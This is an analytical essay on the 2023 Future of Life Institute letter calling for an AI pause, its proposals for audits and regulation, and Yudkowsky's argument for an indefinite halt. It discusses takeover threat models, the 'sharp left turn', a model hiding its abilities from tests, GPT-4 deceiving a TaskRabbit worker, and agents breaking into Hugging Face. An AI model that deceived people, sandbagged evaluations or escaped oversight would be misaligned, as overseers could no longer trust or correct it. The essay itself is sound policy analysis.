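# The plan behind the 2023 AI pause letter: six months to build safety protocols, and the assumption that danger comes gradually

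## What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter in which researchers, executives and other public figures asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. It wanted the laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, and governments to start building the means to regulate AI. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused in response.

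### Authors and signatories

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted the heads of several AI-focused non-profits and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Everyone else learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign, and FLI conceded that some signatories disagreed with parts of it. The 30,000 signatures are therefore good evidence that people were worried about AI, but much weaker evidence that they had thought through a plan.

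FLI had meant to keep the letter under embargo until it was ready, but someone shared it early on social media, and pranksters added false names before FLI could check them. Wide coverage began on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported the appeal for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. FLI's page for the letter later showed 31,810.

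Elon Musk's name drew most of the attention. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, and some people suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Reuters, 31 March 2023), FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, dismissed the idea and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The absences from the list are more telling. FLI's selection of prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators, but not the head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies that would have had to stop.

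### GPT-4 as the dividing line

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text after training on huge quantities of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document, then adjusted it using people's judgements of its answers. GPT-4 accepts images as well as text.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 lower, at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. OpenAI's own results were uneven too. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles on Leetcode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. It also made up facts and could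 not learn from experience. FLI's claim that such systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" was fair for some tasks and premature for others.

A pause on anything "more powerful than GPT-4" needs a measure of power, and the letter contains none, as Kahn pointed out. FLI wrote in its FAQ that most researchers regard the total amount of computation in a training run (the "compute") as a good stand-in for how powerful the resulting system is, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. But OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's compute, citing competition and safety. FLI had to rely on an outside estimate, by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next closest model. Until OpenAI released the number or a regulator picked a threshold, a rival laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit.

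Compute is a reasonable measure up to a point, and the GPT-4 report shows where it stops being one. OpenAI's engineers trained a series of much smaller models and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, C is the compute, a and b are constants that the engineers estimated from the small models, and c is the error that remains however much compute they add. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. The same approach worked fairly well for one set of programming problems. But OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a reasoning task on which earlier models had grown worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A developer could know how well its next model would perform on average without knowing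 what that model would be able to do. FLI was objecting to this when it wrote of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

### The three requests

FLI first asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for "at least six months", which can mean a fixed term or a minimum. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter does not include a method of verification or a list of key actors, though FLI's FAQ describes those actors as a very small pool.

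The pause FLI proposed would have let AI research continue. Companies could have kept selling the systems they had already released, and anyone could have trained models less powerful than GPT-4. FLI also hoped that laboratories would shift their focus to making existing systems more accurate, more transparent and easier to control. It imagined a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed the AI it already had and adapted to it.

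The letter's second request was that AI laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write and implement shared safety protocols for designing and building advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols. FLI set a very high standard, since any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote to that phrase cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a milder test, which a car can pass even if some of its drivers die in crashes. FLI's stricter wording fits the letter's principle that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that this confidence should grow with the size of the possible effects. That principle puts the burden of proof on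 the developer to show that a system is safe.

The third request concerned government. Alongside the technical work, FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up the building of seven things:

1. regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
3. watermarks and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
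4. a system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. public funding for technical research on AI safety;
7. institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, especially to democracy.

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expanded on most of these in a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Accredited outside auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before release. Governments would give a developer access to large amounts of computing power only after it had completed a risk assessment, and the chips would carry software to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Developers of general-purpose systems would face strict liability, which means paying for damage without anyone having to prove that they were careless. On research funding, FLI compared an estimate of about 100 people working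 full-time on AI safety worldwide, which it acknowledged in a footnote was probably too low, with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022.

Nobody could have built all this in six months, and FLI acknowledged in its FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Laboratories were supposed to finish only the safety protocols during the pause.

### Terms in the dispute

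In arguments about the letter, *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, for example, the robot might learn to cover the camera. That misalignment is harmless, but the worry behind the letter is that the same fault could occur in a system that can outthink the people trying to fix it.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do some specified harmful thing, such as break into a computer or deceive a person. FLI's FAQ cites a case documented by OpenAI in which testers prompted GPT-4 into tricking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. An *independent audit* is broader, with outsiders who have access to the evidence checking that a developer has followed its own rules and that its safety claims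 are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an assessment of a company's safety and security practices. A developer can run honest evaluations and still fail an audit, for example by ignoring the results.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last decades or weeks. In a September 2023 interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark gave the usual argument for a short takeoff, which is that once machines do AI research better than people, each improvement helps produce the next and progress becomes very fast.

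A *sudden takeover* is an event in which an AI system seizes lasting control before people get a warning they can act on. Official documents tend to use the broader term "loss of control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes the International AI Safety Report's definition of this as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". That definition covers any speed, whether people lose control over ten years, in full view, or over a weekend. A sudden takeover could also follow a slow takeoff, because a system might improve gradually for years and act only once it was strong enough to win.

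*Gradualism* is the view that dangerous abilities arrive in steps small enough for people to notice, study and correct. A river flood is gradual in this sense, because the water rises over hours or days and people who watch the gauge have time to stack sandbags or leave. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler has no colour or smell, so it can kill a sleeping family without waking them unless someone has already fitted an alarm that detects that gas. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to be that alarm for AI. Their reliability matters much more if AI's dangers are like the gas than if they are like the flood.

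Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti that "a lot of lesser disasters" would come before any that threatened human extinction, and that liability law and oversight now would build habits of safety in the meantime. This suggests he expected the danger to grow gradually. But in the same answer he compared AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff in thick fog, with nobody knowing where the edge is. If so, the lesser disasters may give no indication of how close an extinction-level one is.

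### Six months later

At the end of May 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In April, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. OpenAI may therefore have gone some months without doing what FLI wanted it to stop. Altman said this while criticizing the letter rather than as a concession. He complained that an early version had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 was in training, and that FLI had overlooked the safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. A gap between two training runs, with no shared protocols or outside check, was not the pause the letter asked for.

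The Future of Life Institute marked the end of the six months on 21 September 2023 with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The institute now addressed lawmakers more than laboratories. It asked lawmakers to require registration of large stocks of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licences that developers could obtain only by proving their systems safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that he was "pretty hopeful" about a British summit on AI safety planned for November, and now spoke of slowing AI down rather than pausing it. Six months later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) welcomed new rules in the United States and Europe but wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

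Tegmark said afterwards that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask for one. By that standard he had reason to be pleased, since Senate hearings and polls in favour of slowing down followed, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have prompted some of that anyway. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the campaign had lost its organisers the trust of the developers they needed to persuade. Neither man's view settles whether the plan was any good, because nobody carried it out. If every leading laboratory had stopped in March 2023 and spent the time writing rules, the effect on safety would have depended on what AI danger is like and how it shows itself.

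## How a six-month pause was meant to produce safety

FLI wrote in its FAQ that the leading laboratories would probably like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models. FLI's "central hope" was that they would all stop together, so that none fell behind, and use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely.

### From halt to restart

FLI treated the race as what game theorists call an assurance game. In an assurance game between two laboratories, both like a joint pause best, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. Each needs only confidence that the other will stop, and a public promise might provide that. But if each laboratory would most like to keep training while its rival pauses, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better by pausing together than by racing, yet each gains by breaking its promise, so somebody has to check on them and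 penalise cheating. FLI expected an assurance game but allowed for a prisoner's dilemma by demanding verification and calling on governments to step in if the laboratories did not pause.

A pause would have set some laboratories back more than others. In *FLI open letter*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, one commenter argued that only OpenAI would have to stop, because its rivals were still behind GPT-4. They could assign a couple of teams to safety rules and keep catching up. The result might be several laboratories that were about equally advanced, instead of one leader with room to slow down. FLI responded to a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up.

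Once training had stopped, the laboratories and outside experts would write the safety protocols together. FLI argued in its April 2023 policy paper that halting first would "hold the moving target still". Tests designed for a chatbot may be useless for a system that can operate a computer by itself. Without a pause, the experts could spend six months on rules for GPT-4 and finish just as a laboratory released a system the rules did not fit. FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after a voluntary halt.

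Governments would be working on regulation at the same time. Stuart Russell explained on a World Economic Forum podcast that the technology was moving fast, governments tend to move slowly, and a pause would let regulation catch up. FLI wanted countries to set up AI agencies like those the economist Anton Korinek had proposed. An agency would decide which systems were powerful enough to need oversight, make developers assess the effects of those systems, and have the authority to act on any risks discovered. Auditors of a biomedical research system, for example, would ask whether it could help someone create a new pathogen. The agency would also publish general lessons from these assessments so that developers could learn from each other's mistakes.

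Training would then restart under the new rules, with a risk assessment before each large training run and an auditor's certificate before each release.

### What auditors would check

FLI based its certification scheme on the European Union's draft AI Act. The draft required a "conformity assessment" before a company put a high-risk system into use, and another after any substantial change to it. The United States had only a voluntary framework, which FLI criticised for letting organisations "accept" risks they were creating for other people. FLI wanted compulsory outside audits for general-purpose models, for models trained with large amounts of computing power, and for any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing.

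The auditors would run the model through a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. FLI named two dangers that the benchmarks should cover. One was weaponization, meaning that someone could use the model to make or improve a weapon. The other was unethical behaviour by the model itself, for which FLI pointed to a test for power-seeking and ethical violations that Alexander Pan and colleagues had posted that same month.

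Outside auditors can find dangers that a developer has no reason to look for. FLI's FAQ mentions that in 2022 researchers showed that a model built to design medicines could also design new biochemical weapons. A drug company testing its own software would check whether the medicines worked, but an auditor with a standard list of dangers would also check for poisons.

To get the certificate, the developer would have to show that it had taken "appropriate measures" to reduce the risks, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable" and have procedures in place to limit the harm from them. FLI did not set a pass mark for any test or specify who would decide what was tolerable. If auditors asked a model for help with a nerve agent 200 times and it refused 199 times, the developer could disclose the one failure, call it tolerable and promise to watch for users who try the same thing. That would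 seem to be enough for a certificate under FLI's wording, but it would be much harder to call the system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard FLI set in its letter and repeated in the same policy paper.

The letter was about training, but auditors would certify a system before release, and a system can do harm between training and release. Employees may use it inside the company, or somebody may steal it. FLI itself cited Meta's language model LLaMA, which leaked onto the internet in March 2023 although Meta had restricted access to it.

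FLI wanted a risk assessment before training, with a detailed plan for minimising risks and an account of what could go wrong when other companies built on the system. But at that stage there is no model to test, so the assessors would have to forecast what it will be able to do, which OpenAI had not fully managed with GPT-4. Tests could therefore catch a surprising ability only after the training run that produced it.

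### Six months, or until safety is shown

FLI described the length of the pause differently across its documents. The letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months". In the FAQ, published nine days after the date on the letter, FLI called for a pause "for 6 months". In its policy paper of 12 April, FLI wrote that it had asked laboratories to pause "until they have protocols in place" that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. In its anniversary press release of September 2023, FLI again described a "six month pause".

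If the laboratories had stopped on the date of the letter, the six months would have ended on 22 September 2023. Suppose that by then they had a half-finished draft of the protocols and no agreement on how to test for the worst dangers. Under a fixed-term pause they could have started training again the next morning, but under a conditional pause they would have had to wait until a stated safety condition was met.

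FLI's leaders leaned towards the conditional reading once the six months were up. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, a report from around that time, Tegmark called for a stop to further development until there were globally accepted safety standards. Aguirre went further in a later comment on the letter, saying that a pause has to last until someone has positively demonstrated that the risk is gone, and that nobody should presume it will be temporary. He said developers might find that they do not know how to make the next generation of systems safe, and he thought it possible that no one could.

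Aguirre also wanted outsiders to judge when the condition had been met. A company that pauses until it is satisfied with its own system still faces competition, which gives it a reason to start the pause late and end it early. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre wrote that even companies that take safety seriously keep experimenting until the danger is obvious and only then consider a pause. He compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over the edge of a cliff.

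Aguirre's account deserves some weight because he helped run the institute that wrote the letter. But he gave it after the campaign had failed to produce a pause, and no sentence in the letter makes the end of the pause depend on the protocols. The best support for his reading is the letter's principle that confidence in a system has to come before its development, since following that principle would rule out restarting on a fixed date. Still, a company that read the FAQ in the spring of 2023 would reasonably have understood that it was being asked to stop for six months.

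One person on LessWrong did not believe that any audit or protocol could prove a future AI system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They worried that if the letter succeeded, the companies would agree on some protocols and announce that these made their systems safe. A signatory who then objected that no such protocols existed would have to explain signing a letter that implied people could find them in six months. Another person replied that the proposed pause was for "at least" six months, so somebody with these doubts could sign the letter as a call for an indefinite pause. The critic admitted misreading the letter but still disliked its appeal to governments.

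That reply answers the critic's worry about looking inconsistent. It also means that one signatory could expect training to resume in the autumn while another expected it to stay paused for decades. The vague wording probably helped FLI collect signatures, but a laboratory that wanted to comply would have needed to know whether it was agreeing to stop for months or for decades.

### How safe is safe enough

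A conditional pause needs a clear condition. FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the OECD principle it cited is weak support. The principle sets a milder test, and OECD principles are not legally binding, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out when governments adopted them. The OECD's explanation of the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, notes that consumer protection law and other rules already identify what counts as an unreasonable risk, and leaves governments to work out how far those rules apply to AI.

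Consumer law works well for products like toasters because manufacturers have sold millions of them and regulators can count the fires. A toaster that causes far more fires than its rivals is unreasonably dangerous. There is no such record for an AI system more capable than any before it.

The two standards differ less when the possible harm is enormous. The OECD accepts that some risks need a higher standard of prevention than others, and FLI wanted confidence to increase with the size of a system's possible effects. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth equals 8,000 expected deaths, which no regulator would call reasonable in a consumer product. For a danger like that, both standards would require near certainty of safety.

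FLI's standard still differs from a ban on unreasonable risk in who has to prove what. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so doubt helps the accused. FLI reversed this by making doubt count against the AI system, which stays off until its developer has removed that doubt. Under a ban on unreasonable risk, a developer can go ahead unless someone shows that the risk is too high.

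Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was glad that FLI had published the letter, but this burden of proof was his main worry. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), he thought that FLI's standard was "not so far from a de facto ban". He objected in particular that a developer would have to show that a system's effects would be good, and FLI's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilization. No one could have shown this in advance for the printing press or the internet. He would have asked developers to show that a system could be contained and did not threaten humanity's existence, and to publish risk assessments before releasing it. That standard is still very demanding, but testers would at least know what to look for.

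One LessWrong commenter suggested the modest goal of spending the six months discussing what the safety standard should be. This may be the most realistic use of a short pause that anyone proposed, but the laboratories would still have had no systems that met the standard when the pause ended.

### Five premises

For a pause to end in safety, up to five things have to be true:

1. *Warning*: the pause starts before a dangerous system exists.
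2. *Detection*: tests reveal that a system is dangerous while there is still time to act.
3. *Speed*: people can write, check and adopt good protocols within months.
4. *Correction*: mistakes are survivable, so people can learn from them and improve the rules.
5. *Compliance*: all the key developers stop.

A fixed six-month pause depends on all five premises. The warning premise was easier to defend in 2023 than it may sound, because FLI did not wait for a sign of danger before calling for the halt. According to Aguirre, FLI was responding to the race itself, not to any particular ability of GPT-4. The premise still requires that GPT-4, and whatever people built on top of it, was safe enough to leave running. Mowshowitz was less sure about that than about training. OpenAI gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which connect it to other software and online services, less than two weeks after releasing it. Mowshowitz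 thought that if the model was dangerous at all, the danger would come from additions of this kind, which the pause would not have stopped.

The weakest premise is that six months would be enough. Only the protocols had to be ready by then, but FLI also wanted independent experts to audit them, and it listed "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" among its slower governance measures. Auditing the protocols therefore depended on a system that was expected to take longer to build. Laboratories could have brought in a few outside experts in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. But that would have fallen far short of accredited auditors with the power to refuse a certificate.

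Mowshowitz's criticism of the ARC tests also bears on the detection premise. ARC tested a less capable version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released, and made less effort to turn it into an independent agent than he expected the public to make within a week. He also argued that if GPT-4 had been dangerous enough to fail the tests, training it would already have been unsafe, and the model might have recognised the tests and hidden its abilities. He still thought the tests were worthwhile as a rehearsal for better ones.

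After six months, training would have resumed under a first draft of the rules. First drafts have gaps, so the plan depended on tests to catch what the rules missed, and on people surviving whatever the tests missed. FLI seems to have expected to learn from accidents, since it recommended that governments keep records of AI incidents such as a wrongful arrest caused by a facial recognition system. Aguirre's example of successful regulation, the Federal Aviation Administration, also involves learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and other airlines can fix the fault. If an accident left no one able to investigate, the rules could not be corrected afterward, so good rules would have to be in place before it happened.

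The pause was supposed to give governments time to build the means of verification, but it had to be verifiable from the first day. FLI thought that governments could police a pause through computing power, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few companies make the chips. Governments would monitor data centres and rely on reporting software in the chips. Some Chinese companies had got around American export controls by renting chips through cloud providers, so FLI also wanted cloud providers to check who their customers were. Almost none of this was in place in March 2023. A voluntary halt would have depended on promises, leaks and the small number of companies involved, which Mowshowitz put at four or fewer.

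A conditional pause does not depend on protocols being written quickly. If they take five years, the pause lasts five years, and governments have time to build the monitoring that was missing at the start. It also depends less on later correction, since nobody would restart with rules known to be full of gaps. But detection becomes essential, because somebody eventually has to certify that a system is safe. If the tests can miss a dangerous ability, waiting longer only postpones the mistake, unless researchers use the time to improve the tests. If no test could ever be good enough, the pause becomes a permanent ban. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the opponents Mowshowitz quotes, made the same point when he said that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety".

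Compliance also gets harder the longer a pause lasts. FLI could tell critics that nobody would catch up in six months, but not that nobody would catch up during an open-ended pause. Computing power would grow cheaper, more companies and countries could train a model beyond GPT-4, and each would have a growing reason to leave the agreement. Some critics also fear that the unused computing power could allow a sudden jump when training resumes. So FLI's best answer to the objection about rivals works only if the pause has a fixed end, but its safety standard makes sense only if the pause lasts until developers meet it.

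### Practice for a later pause

Mowshowitz thought both readings missed the main benefit. He expected the halt to have very little direct effect on progress, because OpenAI and Google could keep collecting data, improving their training methods and building products on existing models. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 six months late, the model would benefit from almost six months of extra research. He valued the pause "almost entirely" for its symbolism and the groundwork it would lay. In his view, companies often fail to cooperate because none of them believes the others will, and a pause that held would show them that cooperation was possible. They could then agree on safety protocols and, later, on regulation.

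This reading explains the choice of six months better than the others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why FLI had not picked six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz answered that six weeks is too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years, while companies might accept six months and then keep going. His answer to people who thought a pause in 2023 was premature was that companies need to practise before the danger arrives, because by the time a pause is clearly necessary it will be too late to learn how to arrange one.

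A pause meant as practice for coordination does not need to produce good protocols or working tests in six months. But companies do need to comply, because ignoring the pause would teach people that cooperation is hopeless. One LessWrong commenter feared that companies would ignore the letter, nothing visibly bad would follow, and ignoring people who worry about AI safety would become the norm. Danger must also come gradually enough to leave time for real coordination after the practice. Mowshowitz thought there would be enough time, because he saw little chance that a system like GPT-5 would threaten humanity's existence.

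The most doubtful assumption is that an easy pause prepares companies for a hard one. Mowshowitz defended the six months partly by arguing that OpenAI would lose little of its lead. But a company that pauses when it has little to lose shows almost nothing about what it would do if stopping meant losing the race. The pause would more plausibly have built practical skills than trust. The companies would have had to define which training runs counted, name people to talk to one another, and find some way to check each other's claims. They could have used all of that again in a later pause, even one that was much harder to keep.

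In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed this distinction between preparing to slow down and doing so. He wrote that until OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month, he would have opposed forcing the whole industry to pause, because the tools for doing it were poor and it was too early. He did support preparing for a pause, and requiring any single company to stop if it could not pass safety tests.

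OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. No head of a leading laboratory had signed FLI's 2023 letter. Supporting work on the means to pause is much easier than pausing, so the endorsements are limited evidence that either company would stop when asked. The signatories also wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace progress across the industry, more than three years after FLI had asked for a verifiable pause.

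## Why those who expect a sudden takeover reject the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and has warned for about twenty years that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. On 29 March 2023 TIME published his response to FLI's letter, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He refused to sign because he thought FLI understated the danger and asked for too little.

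MIRI later reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. With anything like current methods, whoever builds an AI far smarter than people will most likely get one that does not do what they want and does not care about them.
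2. People would lose a conflict with such an AI completely, and everyone would die.
3. Nobody would be left to learn from that failure, so the methods for making such a system safe have to work the first time.
4. Developing methods that reliable could take decades.
5. Nobody can calculate in advance when a system will become dangerous, and a laboratory could cross the line without noticing.
6. Six months therefore cannot be enough, and large training runs have to stop until people know how to do this safely.

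Yudkowsky based the first premise on the fact that engineers can train a model without understanding the billions of numbers inside it, so they cannot check whether it cares about anyone. He thought that people could in principle build an AI that cared, but that nobody yet knew how.

For the second premise he relied mostly on comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs. He also gave one example of how software could act in the physical world. Some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and an AI could use such a service to build organisms or machines. The comparisons assume a huge gap in ability, which many of his critics doubt. In the LessWrong discussion of the Future of Life Institute's letter, one commenter argued that even a superhuman system would be short of computing power,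 reliable data, robots and money, and that overcoming those limits would take decades. Another replied that it could get money by trading or fraud, and get into other computers by blackmailing the people who held the passwords. No such system existed, so neither had evidence about one. But if the build-up does take years, people might notice it during that time.

The estimate of decades in the fourth premise is rough. Yudkowsky observed that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. The time spent on one problem is a poor guide to how long a different one will take. However, his conclusion about the letter would hold even if the work took only three years, because a fixed six-month pause would still end two and a half years too early.

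His conclusion also does not need his near certainty that everyone would die. In the LessWrong comments on Yudkowsky's article, one person compared AI to taking a flight. Suppose that a safe flight is worth +10 to the passenger and that dying is worth −1,000. If x is the probability of surviving, the flight is worth taking when

10x − 1,000(1 − x) > 0,

which means that x has to be above about 99%. With the same numbers for AI, anyone who put the chance of extinction above 1% should want to slow down. The commenter made up the two values, and the sum leaves out what a delay would cost, including deaths from diseases that a safe AI might have cured. It also assumes that waiting would lower the risk. Still, it shows why somebody who thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong could support a long halt.

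### An indefinite worldwide halt

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He would have considered exempting AIs trained only on biology problems and not on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

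Governments would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a developer under an unchanged cap could train a system that would have needed 1,024 times as much compute at the start.

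To enforce the halt, Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU sold and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. He thought member countries should accept some risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate. Some readers thought he was proposing a nuclear attack, so he explained two days later that he meant conventional strikes and still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. His precedent for such strikes was Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981.

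Yudkowsky did not expect any government to do this, and he had come to the idea late. Before 2023 he had told people who hoped for a policy solution that they should first get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. When someone brought this up in the comments on his TIME article, he replied that he was still no great optimist about policy but that "there is just nothing else left." MIRI has given a further reason for alarm. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made them think it more likely that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas.

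### The first critical try

Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the third premise. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he called the problem the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everybody if its goals are wrong. In his view, people can make repeated mistakes with weaker systems but get only one attempt at that one.

Space probes are closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind than aviation, Aguirre's model for AI regulation, because engineers can test a probe for years on the ground but usually cannot repair it after launch. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, describe a gap between "before", when an AI cannot kill everyone, and "after", when it can. They argue that engineers have to do all their learning before, and that what they learn has to work after.

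This leaves room for a lot of useful trial and error. If lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, the first critical try could be about as risky as the first flight of an airliner whose designers have built ten similar ones. The premise rules out learning from the final failure, but showing that the earlier lessons will not be enough takes a separate argument.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's article made a point they attributed to Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher. If abilities were running far ahead of alignment, GPT-4 should have been less aligned than GPT-3, but OpenAI had reported the opposite. Another commenter answered that a system can behave well up to some level of power and badly beyond it. They recalled a video in which larger language models gave worse answers than smaller ones when asked what happens if you break a mirror. That example shows that a trend can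 reverse, but giving wrong answers is very different from attempting a takeover. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is real evidence, but both models were far too weak to show what happens at the level of power Yudkowsky fears.

### The sharp left turn

Soares had given a reason to expect a reversal in a June 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would start to carry over to many fields that nobody had trained it in, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment would not. He called this the "sharp left turn".

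His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and did so by giving them a taste for food and sex. For an ape, following those tastes was almost the same as spreading its genes. Humans then became clever enough to understand genetics and could have started pursuing descendants directly. Instead they kept the tastes and invented condoms. For millions of years, what the animals wanted had matched what evolution selected for, but only because the apes could not do anything that would break the match.

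The same could happen with an AI that a company trains to get a manager's approval before moving money. While the system is weak, it can get approval only by making an honest case, and it behaves well in every test. Later it becomes able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. If the training taught it to obtain approval without distinguishing that from respecting the manager's judgement, it can now easily move money whenever it likes. Its goal was already wrong during the earlier tests, but nobody could have seen this, even though it hid nothing.

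Yudkowsky argues in the 2022 essay that abilities would carry over better than goals because failures expose false beliefs but not unintended goals. An engineer with a mistaken idea about metal will build bridges that fall down, whatever the bridges are for. A system whose goal differs from its makers' meets no such correction as long as both goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The system can therefore get better at physics without its goal getting any closer to theirs.

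The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argued that humans pulled away from evolution because people learn within a lifetime and pass on knowledge through culture, far too fast for genetic change to keep up. AI developers, unlike evolution, can keep correcting a model as it improves, because their training changes what the model has learned. This weakens the analogy a good deal. But developers can correct only behaviour that they see and recognise as bad, and in the approval example there was nothing to see until the system became persuasive.

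The sharp left turn is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, and the evidence for it is an analogy and an argument about training. Both are good reasons to worry that tests on weak systems will mislead, but they don't show that nothing will carry over to stronger ones. The worry is still serious for FLI's plan, because auditors would certify each new system using tests designed by studying earlier, weaker ones.

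### A system that can pass the audit

The sharp left turn does not require an AI to deceive anybody. If it does deceive people, audits get much harder.

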